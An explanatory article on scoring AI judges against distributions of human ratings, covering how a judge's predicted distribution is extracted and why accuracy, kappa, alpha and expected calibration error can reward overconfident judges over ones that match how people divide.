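# Scoring an AI judge against distributions of human ratings: accuracy, calibration and KL divergence

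## Human ratings as distributions, and what a judge predicts

An AI judge is an AI system, almost always a large language model, that rates the outputs of other systems in place of people. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot improves on the last one needs ratings of thousands of responses, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. A language model can read the same instructions as a human rater and give a verdict in seconds, which is why Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, describe such judges as a scalable alternative to repeated human evaluation. Some judges rate one response at a time and others pick the better of two. Developers also use judges' verdicts as the reward signal when they train new models.

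An AI judge is useful only if its ratings resemble the ones people would give, so its builders compare the two. This comparison is simple when each item has one human rating, but harder when it has several, because people often disagree.

### Why raters differ

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) analyses a dataset of chatbot conversations in which five people rated each response. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. Such figures can make disagreement look stronger than it is. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one rater called a tie while the other preferred one answer. When two raters both had a preference, they mostly chose the same answer.

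Some of the spread comes from mistakes, such as when a tired rater misreads the response or clicks the wrong button. Some comes from ambiguity in the item or the instructions, which can lead two careful people to answer different questions. Some also comes from differing values; *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes, for example, that people's beliefs and identities shape what they find offensive.

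If slips explained all disagreement, a majority vote would recover the right answer and the spread of ratings would be useless. But if ambiguity and values explain most of it, the spread is a fact about the item that a good judge could predict. The evidence leans towards the second explanation. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier analyses that trace most disagreement to systematic causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a similar result from a case study where annotators checked one another's labels. Much of the variation came from stable personal tendencies and from pairs of people who consistently agreed or clashed. The case study covers only one labelling task, though, and the mix of causes surely varies between tasks.

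### The notation, and a real item

An item is one thing to rate, such as a response or a pair of responses. Its rating distribution, *p*, is the share of the whole rater population that would choose each option. Researchers don't observe *p* directly because they ask only a few raters. The shares among those raters are the observed frequencies, *p̂* (read "p-hat"). If three of five raters choose an option, its *p̂* is 0.6. The majority label is the option that most of the item's raters chose. A contested item is one on which the population is divided.

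*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) spells out the usual assumption that each rating is an independent draw from *p*. Under this assumption, *p̂* is right on average and gets closer to *p* as raters are added. The paper acknowledges that a single *p* is a simplification, since a population can contain groups with different distributions. A 60/40 split might mean that every rater is unsure, or that two groups of raters are each sure of a different answer.

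Most datasets have three to five ratings per item. ChaosNLI has 100, so it is the usual dataset for studying *p̂* with little sampling error. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the ratings for 4,645 items in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In 3,113 items, the rater reads a premise and a statement and decides whether, given the premise, the statement is definitely correct ("entailment"), definitely incorrect ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 1,532, the rater chooses which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Raters had to pick one option even when unsure, and the researchers used hidden test questions with near-unanimous answers to filter out careless raters.

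One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement paired with it is "A woman is listening to music." Of the 100 raters, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment, so the majority label is neutral and *p̂* = (0.07, 0.93, 0), in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction. An earlier dataset had five ratings of the same item, three for entailment and two for neutral, which give *p̂* = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and a majority label of entailment.

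That item is not typical of ordinary data, because for the premise-and-statement part Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the five earlier raters had agreed. With the new ratings, the majority label differed from the old one for about a quarter of these items from one source dataset and nearly a third from the other. Some items stayed divided even with 100 raters. When the premise described an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the statement said she was sewing, the votes split 35, 31 and 34, so barely a third of the raters chose the "majority" label. Researchers still test judges on the dataset. Lyu and colleagues include it among their benchmarks, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses its frequencies as the target for a panel of judges.

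The judge's predicted distribution, *q*, is the probability that it gives to each option. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) trained BERT-Large, an early language model, on the task and show a few of its predictions in *Chaos NLI*, the web page that accompanies the data. In one story, Ruth is playing video games and ends up winning "the game" easily. The options are that she started a new game or that she challenged a friend to golf. People split 58 to 42. BERT-Large gave the options probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, so it picked the majority label but gave almost no probability to the option that 42 people preferred.

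BERT-Large outputs a distribution over the options by design. A current judge is a general-purpose model that writes text, so evaluators have to choose how to turn its output into a *q*. The three common methods can give quite different distributions for the same model and item.

### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The evaluator puts the item and the instructions into the prompt, asks for the verdict alone, and reads off the probabilities at the point where the verdict comes next. Several tokens can spell the same verdict ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), so the evaluator sums the probabilities for each option and divides by the total over all options. For a yes/no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation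 is

*q*(yes) = *S*(yes) / (*S*(yes) + *S*(no)),

where *S* is the summed probability of the tokens for that verdict. Suppose the "yes" tokens carry 0.72, the "no" tokens carry 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 sits on irrelevant tokens. Then *q*(yes) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

This takes a single call, generates almost no text and involves no sampling error, but it needs token probabilities, which are hard to get from commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveyed commercial models released up to March 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and then only for the top five tokens, which is too few to cover a ten-point scale. GPT-4.1 returned the top 20. Models with downloadable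 weights have no such limit.

The other problem is that token probabilities tend to be too extreme. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability on the "heads" token should have matched the number in the prompt, but it was far off. They then had models predict how groups of people had answered survey questions, and measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4's token probabilities were on average 0.550 away from the human answers, which is worse than the 0.363 that equal probability on every option would have scored. Rescaling the token probabilities with a single "temperature" parameter reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273,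 so they did hold useful information but were far too concentrated.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict sharpens its token probabilities further. The probabilities are then conditional on that particular chain of reasoning. Suppose a judge argues for "acceptable" in 70% of runs and "not acceptable" in 30%, and always gives 0.99 to the conclusion it argued for. Its probability of "acceptable" over all runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but any single run shows either 0.99 or 0.01. The uncertainty is in which conclusion the judge argues for, and that is settled before it gives the verdict.

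Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much reasoning narrows a judge's token distribution in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. When GPT-4o scored single responses from one benchmark, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When it chose between two responses, the average fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The spread shrank in every setting they tabulated, for both GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

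### Counting repeated runs

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by averaging over chains of reasoning. It runs the judge *m* times on the same item, with fresh reasoning each time, and takes the share of runs that end in each verdict as *q*. This works for any model that returns text. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) falls back on ten runs only for models that don't provide token probabilities.

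This method takes *m* runs instead of one, and a small *m* gives a coarse *q*. With ten runs, each estimated probability must be a multiple of 0.1, and an option with a true probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of never appearing. Maia Polo and colleagues add a small constant, such as 0.01, to each option's probability and rescale, so that no option has a probability of zero.

More runs reduce the sampling error, but the frequencies still measure how one model varies between its own attempts, which need not match how people differ from one another. They also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of runs from 10 to 30 for the model Gemma-2-9B, and its mean squared error against the target distribution fell only from 0.125 to 0.122. The target came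 from another AI model voting under different personas, so the result is weak evidence about people, but it does suggest that too few runs was not the main source of error.

### Asking for a number

The evaluator can also ask the judge what percentage of raters would call a response acceptable. This takes one call and works with any model. The judge can reason first without being forced into an extreme answer, because its reasoning can end in "60%" as easily as in "99%".

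The wording of the question affects what *q* means. "How confident are you that this is acceptable?" is about the judge's own verdict, while "what share of raters would accept it?" is about *p*. A judge could report complete confidence that most people accept a response and also predict that four in ten would reject it. Ni and colleagues ask for the share, while Hsiao asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, so their *q* values are not interchangeable.

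Stated probabilities have tended to be too high and to cluster on round numbers, and they change with the prompt. Hsiao warned judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue both sides before answering, which cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error by more than half. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which asking for a probability for every option, with a sum of 1, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

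Even so, the numbers a model states usually come closest to the human split. In Meister and colleagues' survey task, GPT-4 did best when it wrote out the distribution, with a distance of 0.229. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge that compared pairs of responses and found an average calibration error of 0.12 for its stated probabilities and 0.27 for its token probabilities. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models match a human distribution more closely when they describe it than when they are sampled repeatedly, though models trained specifically on behavioural data tend to show the reverse.

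Ni and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison, with 120 matched settings in which only the method changed. Stating the split beat sampling ten answers in 92.5% of settings on randomly drawn items and in 98.3% on contested ones, but in only 28.3% when the task was to predict the majority label. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the prompt for the sampled answers asked for the most likely human label, so ten correct answers would all be the same. Even so, the reversal matters because it shows that the better way to get *q* depends on what the evaluator wants it for. Any score for a judge therefore reflects both the judge and the method used to extract *q*.

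### Four judges

An invented example keeps the arithmetic small. Raters call each response "acceptable" or "not acceptable". On half the items, 90% of the rater population would say "acceptable". On the other half, the contested items, 60% would. The majority label is therefore "acceptable" everywhere. Suppose for now that *p* is available exactly, with no sampling error. Four judges give "acceptable" the following probabilities:

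| | 90% items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Rater population (*p*) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Judge B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Judge C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge D | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Judge A is nearly certain about every item. Judge B gives every item the overall rate, which is the average of 0.90 and 0.60. Judge C reproduces *p*. Judge D matches *p* on the easy half. On the contested half it misses by 0.15, as Judge B does, but Judge D's prediction is too low and falls below 0.5.

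If the aim is to predict how people rate, Judge C is the best by construction, and a score that ranks another judge above it must be measuring something else. The order of the other three is less obvious and depends on the score. Maia Polo and colleagues report three scores. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's most probable option is the majority label. Calibration error groups the options to which the judge gave about the same probability and measures the gap between that probability and how often people chose those options. KL divergence measures, item by item and on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability the judge's *q* gives to people's actual ratings than *p* does.

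## What accuracy measures and what it misses

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's most probable option is the majority label. In the worked example, that label is always "acceptable". Judges A, B and C give it a probability above 0.5 on every item, so all three score 100%. Judge D gives it only 0.45 on the contested half of the items, so its verdict there is "not acceptable" and it scores 50%.

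Accuracy therefore penalizes Judge D's mistake but gives Judges A and C the same score, even though Judge A predicts that 1 person in 100 will reject a contested response when 40 will. The score depends only on which option is most probable in *p* and in *q*, so a judge's probabilities can change a lot without affecting its accuracy.

### Agreement with a randomly drawn rater

An evaluator can compare the judge's verdict with individual raters' choices instead of the majority label. Random-rater agreement is the probability that a randomly drawn rater chose the same option as the judge. For a single item, it equals *p*(*v*), the share of raters who chose the judge's verdict *v*. Judges A, B and C agree with 90% of people on the easy half and 60% on the contested half, so they average 75%. Judge D agrees with 90% on the easy half and 40% on the contested half, for an average of 65%.

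Disagreement among people now affects the score, but only by lowering it for every judge. No verdict can match more raters than the largest group contains, so over *N* items

(1/*N*) Σ *pᵢ*(*vᵢ*) ≤ (1/*N*) Σ maxₖ *pᵢ*(*k*).

The right-hand side is the average share of the largest group, which is the ceiling on accuracy. In the example the ceiling is 75%, and Judges A, B and C all reach it. On the ChaosNLI item about the woman at the loom, no verdict could agree with more than 35% of the raters. A score of 75% might come from a perfect judge on divided items or a mediocre one on easy items, and the evaluator needs to know the ceiling to tell which.

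Judge C can't do better by varying its verdicts. Suppose it drew each verdict at random from its own *q*, so that it called 40% of the contested responses "not acceptable". Its verdicts would vary as people's do, but it would agree with a random rater only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on the easy half and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on the contested half, an average of 67%. Two people drawn at random agree equally often. Judge A's agreement rate is eight points higher because its verdicts never vary.

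### Why copying the majority is optimal

Calderon, Reichart and Dror prove a general version of this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Their test checks whether a judge could replace a human rater. For each item, they leave out one rater and compare the share of the remaining raters that the judge matches with the share that the left-out rater matches. The judge wins the item if its share is at least as large. They average the wins over all items and all choices of the left-out rater. A judge that always gives the panel's majority vote wins every time, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

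Suppose three of five raters say "acceptable" and two say "not acceptable", and the judge says "acceptable". If the left-out rater is one of the three, the judge gave the same answer, and the tie counts as a win. If the left-out rater is one of the two, the judge matches three of the remaining four raters and the left-out rater matches one. In general, leaving out a rater who disagreed with the majority removes one vote for that rater's answer and none for the majority's.

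This argument works for both a 3–2 vote and a 4–1 vote, so the optimal verdict doesn't depend on how close the vote was. The theorem assumes that the judge can copy the vote of the panel that scores it, including the left-out rater's vote, but a real judge can only predict that vote. Its best verdict is still the most common option in *p*, and a developer who selects judges on accuracy alone has no reason to prefer Judge C to Judge A.

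### Noise in the majority label

The figures so far assume that the evaluator knows *p*. In practice the majority label comes from a few raters, and on a contested item they can easily land on the wrong side. If 60% of the population would say "acceptable", the probability that at least two of three raters say so is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

For a 90% item, the same formula gives 0.972. Judge C, which reproduces *p* exactly, therefore scores only about 81% against three-rater labels, and the missing 19 points are due to the labels. With five raters, the two probabilities rise to 0.683 and 0.991.

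| Reference label | Judges A, B and C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 75% | 65% |
| Majority of three | 81% | 66% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 65% |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | 50% |

The first row of the table shows accuracy with a panel of one, which is random-rater agreement. Judge C's score rises by 25 points from the first row to the last although the judge is the same, so accuracy figures from datasets with different panel sizes aren't comparable. Small panels also understate the differences between judges. Judge D trails the others by 50 points when scored against the population's majority, but by only 15 with a panel of three.

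Adding raters makes the majority label more reliable, but only slowly. On a 60/40 item, a panel needs more than 60 raters for its majority to match the population's 95% of the time. *Minority Reports* (2025) looks for the smallest number of raters that keeps the chance of a wrong majority below a chosen threshold. Its method also predicts when another rater would disagree with the eventual majority and can cancel that assignment. In simulations on image labels, this removed 35% of the repeat ratings and left the majority labels almost unchanged. This is sensible if the evaluator only wants the majority label, but cancelling dissenting votes also discards evidence about *p*.

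Noisy labels can change rankings as well as scores. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to rankings of AI systems based on majority-vote labels when only a random subset of the raters votes. If a single vote decides an item, dropping that rater can flip the label, which can reverse the order of two systems with close scores. A flipped label can also reverse the order of two judges with similar accuracies.

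### Ratings with two peaks

On a rating scale, evaluators often replace the majority label with the mean or median rating. Suppose half the raters give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, perhaps because it takes a side on a political question. A judge that answers 3 matches the mean but agrees with no rater, while a judge that answers 1 agrees with half the raters but misses the mean by two points.

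The second half of Calderon and colleagues' theorem proves that when the score is root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared distance from the raters), the optimal judge answers with the mean. On the two-peaked item, that judge is two points from every rater. A human who answered 5 matches half the raters but is four points from the rest, which gives a larger squared error. The judge therefore scores better than every human on the panel, even though none of them would give its rating.

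The median has the same weakness. In an example from *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), three raters give 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3, although two of the three raters are two points away from it. The paper's own summary score avoids this problem by comparing the judge with individual ratings, but it gives this item a weight of zero because the raters agree less than random scores would. The item therefore can't help an evaluator find out whether the judge recognises a polarising response.

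### Judges that seem to agree as well as people do

Many studies defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* how this comparison can mislead. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a set of premise-and-statement pairs with five human ratings each, and compared the model's majority answer with the human majority. Their main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Across one half of the dataset, alpha was 0.72 between judge and majority and 0.70 among the human raters, so the judge looked as good as a person. They then split the items by how many raters had agreed.

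| Raters who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha among raters | Alpha, judge and majority | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three of five or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

On items where all five people agreed, the judge got about one in nine wrong. It looked equal to people overall only because it appeared much better than them on the divided items. Elangovan and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simulated labeller that answered at random, which could also look as good as people when enough items were divided. If two raters disagree, a third label matches either one of them or neither, so it cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other.

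Part of the illusion comes from comparing the judge with the majority label but each human with other individuals. The worked example has the same flaw, since two people agree 67% of the time, while Judge A agrees with the majority of three people 81% of the time, even though it cannot identify which items are contested.

He and colleagues corrected for this on three software datasets. They held out each human rater in turn, compared that person's ratings with the median of the others, and used the result as the standard for the judge. In one dataset, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The judge, Mistral Large, reached an alpha of 0.28 with the median rating, compared with 0.23 among the students. A held-out student reached 0.40 with the median of the other eight. With only 124 items, that difference could be due to chance.

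In a larger dataset, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. GPT-4 seemed far better than people at rating how well messages in the contested half explained the reason for a change, with an alpha of 0.63 against 0.40. But the held-out human reached 0.57, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

Under a fairer standard, GPT-4-turbo still looked much better than people on code summaries whose three raters all gave different scores for content. He and colleagues suspected that the lead came from how they had picked those items, since choosing items because certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will agree poorly. They tested this by putting a human in the judge's place and picking items on which the other two raters disagreed. The human, who had no special ability, led by 0.48 in alpha on Java code and 0.39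 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges. Some contested groups were very small (one had only 23 Java summaries), so the exact gaps there deserve little weight, but the comparison with the held-out human is hard to dismiss.

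### What the drop on divided items means

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, view the models more favourably. They took yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled every text from the same instructions. For each text, the researchers held out one researcher's label and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't.

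In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the models agreed with the held-out human on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were about 81% and 65%. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions, and that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. They acknowledge that the coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. This and the difference in tasks may explain some of the contrast with He and colleagues.

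A judge's accuracy can drop in this way even if it can't identify which texts are ambiguous. In the worked example, Judge A assigns 0.99 to the same answer for every text. It agrees with a third rater 78% of the time when the first two agree and 68% when they don't, only because raters split more often on the contested items. Judge C's verdicts show the same drop.

Comparing the models with one another gives better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues measured how divided the 13 models were on each text with 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of models that answered yes. The measure runs from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more consistent studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used two AI judges to mark answers to riddles, found a similar pattern. Human raters disagreed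 on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the judges agreed. Disagreement among judges therefore gives information about where people will disagree, which is lost when each judge is scored only on accuracy.

Clearer instructions can also raise the ceiling on agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models agreed better with the humans. A low score on the first version would have reflected the instructions more than the models.

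### Kappa, alpha and correlation

Evaluators often report a more elaborate agreement measure in place of accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them without regard to the item. Krippendorff's alpha is similar. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle more than two raters.

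The correction matters when most items have the same label. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, includes a judge that checks for failures on the user's side of the conversation. A human had marked 90 of 100 conversations as passes. The judge agreed with the human on 77, with a kappa of 0.142, while a judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed on 90.

But kappa still uses only one verdict per item. Judges A, B and C give identical verdicts, so no formula based only on those verdicts can separate them. In the worked example kappa also makes the ranking worse, because it puts Judge D, which is wrong about the majority on every contested item, above the judge that knows *p* exactly. With three raters per item, 81% of the majority labels are "acceptable". Judge C labels every item "acceptable", so its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.81 and its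 kappa is zero. Judge D labels half the items "acceptable", and has an observed agreement of 0.66, a chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.32.

Lopsided labels can produce a low alpha despite high agreement in real data too. In one of Elangovan and colleagues' comparisons between two chatbots, Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human verdict on 92% of the 26 items where people were unanimous, but alpha was −0.02. Nearly every verdict favoured the same chatbot, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. Elangovan and colleagues also argue that these measures rest on assumptions that don't fit an AI judge. Alpha assumes that raters are interchangeable, but a model can't simply stand in for a person. Chance correction is meant for random errors, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake. The measures also count every disagreement as an error, as if each item had one correct answer.

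Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, and it ignores constant errors. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low and still has a correlation of 0.95 with people. Evaluators can use more of *q* by correlating probabilities instead of verdicts, but Judges C and D in the worked example still both correlate perfectly with *p*, because both give lower probabilities to the contested items. A correlation also depends heavily on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers on the same summaries.

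Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the spread of ratings. They group items by their majority or median human rating, then use Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the pooled human ratings in each group with the judge's pooled ratings. This divergence is a symmetric version of KL divergence and is zero when two distributions are equal. The measure would penalize Judge A, whose verdicts over repeated runs would be 99% "acceptable", compared with 75% for people. But it would give both Judge B and Judge C a perfect score, since both average 75% over the group. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide mismatches on individual items, and also recommend reporting agreement at each level of human consensus.

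### Where accuracy is the right score

When an item has a right answer, a split vote means that somebody made a mistake. Han and colleagues tested 54 models on 1,994 such items, where the task was to rate a system's answer as right, partly right or wrong by comparing it with a known correct answer. Three trained experts rated each item, and kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.80. A judge has little reason to reproduce the spread of ratings on these items, because the spread mostly comes from errors.

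The majority label is also a good estimate in such cases. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which a majority vote estimates a true label with the lowest possible error. If raters work independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three gives the right label 64.8% of the time. This is the same figure as before, but the 40% who dissent are now wrong, so the evaluator loses nothing by ignoring them.

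Other questions have no answer key, but people still treat them as yes-or-no questions. In the pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, raters found it natural to say whether a reply made sense in a conversation but struggled to say which of two sensible replies made more sense, so the researchers chose a yes/no rating. If *p* is close to 0 or 1 for most such items, the majority label loses little information.

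Accuracy is also a suitable measure for a system that has to act on a yes/no verdict. Suppose a website must either publish or block each response, wants to follow the majority, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. It should publish a response whenever more than half of people would accept it. Judges A, B and C lead it to the same correct decision every time, so the extra information in Judge C's probabilities makes no difference to its decisions. Judge D leads it to block every contested response.

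All of this depends on the threshold being one half. If the website instead blocks anything that more than 30% of people would reject, it should block the contested responses, which 40% reject, and publish the rest. Judge C's probabilities lead to the right decision on every item, and so do Judge D's, since it predicts that 55% will reject a contested response. Judges A and B predict 1% and 25% for those responses, so a website using either one would publish everything and be wrong on half the items, even though both judges have 100% accuracy.

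## Calibration error: against the majority label and against the ratings

A website that blocks whatever more than 30% of people would reject needs its judge's probabilities to match the shares of raters who choose each label. When the judge gives "not acceptable" a probability of 0.4, about 40% of raters should choose it. A judge that meets this standard is calibrated, and calibration error measures how far a judge is from meeting it. Evaluators compute the error against either the majority label or the ratings themselves. In the worked example, Judge A ranks first on one version and last on the other.

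### The usual calculation

The most common version is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each item, the evaluator notes the judge's most probable option, the probability the judge gave it (its confidence), and whether it is the majority label. The evaluator then sorts the *N* items into bins of similar confidence and computes

ECE = Σₘ (*Nₘ* / *N*) × |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|,

where *Nₘ* is the number of items in bin *m*, acc(*m*) is the judge's accuracy on them and conf(*m*) is its average confidence. If a judge has an average confidence of 0.9 on the 100 items in a bin and gets 80 of them right, the bin has a gap of 0.10.

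Judges A, B and C always pick the majority label, so their accuracy is 1 and any confidence below 1 adds to their calibration error. Judge A's confidence is always 0.99, so its ECE is 0.01. Judge B's is always 0.75, so its ECE is 0.25. Judge C's confidence is too low by 0.10 on the easy half and by 0.40 on the contested half, which also averages to an ECE of 0.25. Judge D has the same gap of 0.10 on the easy half. On the contested half it assigns "not acceptable" a probability of 0.55 and is always wrong, so the gap there is 0.55 and its ECE is 0.325.

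The overconfident judge scores best by a wide margin, and the judge that reproduces *p* scores no better than the one that gives every item the same probability.

### Why a perfect predictor scores badly

Baan and colleagues showed in 2022 that this result is general. They start from the requirement that a judge with *q* = *p* on every item should count as perfectly calibrated. Such a judge always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the share of the largest group, which is below 1 wherever people disagree. All the gaps therefore point the same way, and they add up to

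ECE = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ maxₖ *pᵢ*(*k*).

The subtracted term is the highest rate at which a judge can agree with a randomly chosen rater, which was 75% in the example. The more the raters disagree, the worse a perfect judge scores, and its score can improve only if it predicts more agreement than there is.

They tested this on the ChaosNLI items taken from the SNLI dataset. A perfect predictor, which copied the frequencies among the 100 raters, had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained on the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it picked the wrong label on about a quarter of the items. Checking every option's probability against the majority label, instead of only the top option's, gave the same order, with errors of 0.16 for the perfect predictor and 0.10 for RoBERTa. The argument doesn't depend on the model, though RoBERTa's scores are now of historical interest.

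This depends on the human split being the right target. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Baan and colleagues treat the share of raters as the correct probability by definition, whatever the task. If raters are each right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, a large panel's majority is almost certainly right. A judge that gives its answer a probability of 0.99 is then well calibrated about which answer is right, and one that gives it 0.6 is underconfident. On such items, ECE against the majority label is as sensible a measure as accuracy. The objection is much weaker when people disagree about what is offensive or which reply is better, since more raters would not settle the question.

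### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a standard way to reduce a model's ECE. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales:

*q*_T(*k*) = *q*(*k*)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *q*(*j*)^(1/*T*).

With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and a *T* below 1 sharpens it. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. The evaluator usually picks the *T* that maximizes the average log probability of the reference labels on a separate set of items.

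Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa with *T* = 2.0. They chose that value to minimize ECE on the test items themselves, so the result is a best case. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the human frequencies fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The largest errors shrank, but fewer items closely matched the human split.

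A single *T* can't do much better, because two items with the same *q* before scaling have the same *q* afterwards. A temperature of about 4.2 turns Judge A's 0.99 into 0.75 on every item, which makes its outputs identical to Judge B's. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) gives real examples from online comments that five people rated for the severity of cyberbullying. On comments that divided the raters, a temperature-scaled model still put most of its probability on one severity level, while a model trained on the rating distributions followed the raters' split.

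The choice of reference label also affects *T*. If an evaluator fits *T* to majority labels, contested items lower it, because a higher probability on the majority option improves the fit however close the vote was. For Judge C, the best *T* is as close to zero as possible. That would turn both 0.90 and 0.60 into almost exactly 1, bring its ECE to zero and remove all the information its probabilities held about disagreement.

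Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with artificial data in three clusters. In two clusters all raters agree on the label, and in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% another. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then fitted *T* to majority labels too. The fitted *T* was 0.62, which made the network more confident. ECE against the majority label fell from 0.033 to 0.011, but ECE against randomly drawn ratings rose from 0.063 to 0.096. Two other standard correction methods gave similar results, which suggests that the problem came from the labels rather than the method.

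Fitting *T* to the ratings corrects this. On photographs that many people had labelled, it raised one model's *T* from 2.03 to 3.18. One randomly chosen rating per item worked as well as the full distribution on all four of Tao and colleagues' datasets, though two used simulated ratings. Single ratings are noisy but right on average, whereas majority labels are always biased towards certainty.

### Calibration against the ratings

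The same change of reference gives a better definition of calibration. Let *Y* be the choice of a randomly drawn rater. A judge is calibrated against the ratings if, for every option *k* and probability *x*,

Pr(*Y* = *k* | *q*(*k*) = *x*) = *x*.

A judge is calibrated against the ratings if, among the items where it gives an option probability *x*, a share *x* of ratings choose that option. This definition doesn't use the majority label, and a judge whose distribution *q* equals the rating distribution *p* always meets it.

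Maia Polo and colleagues use this definition to check judges against human ratings. For each option, such as "acceptable", they sort the items by the probability the judge gave that option and divide them into ten bins of equal size. In each bin, they calculate the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the share of ratings that chose the option. The average of the ten differences is the error for that option, and the average over all options is the judge's calibration error.

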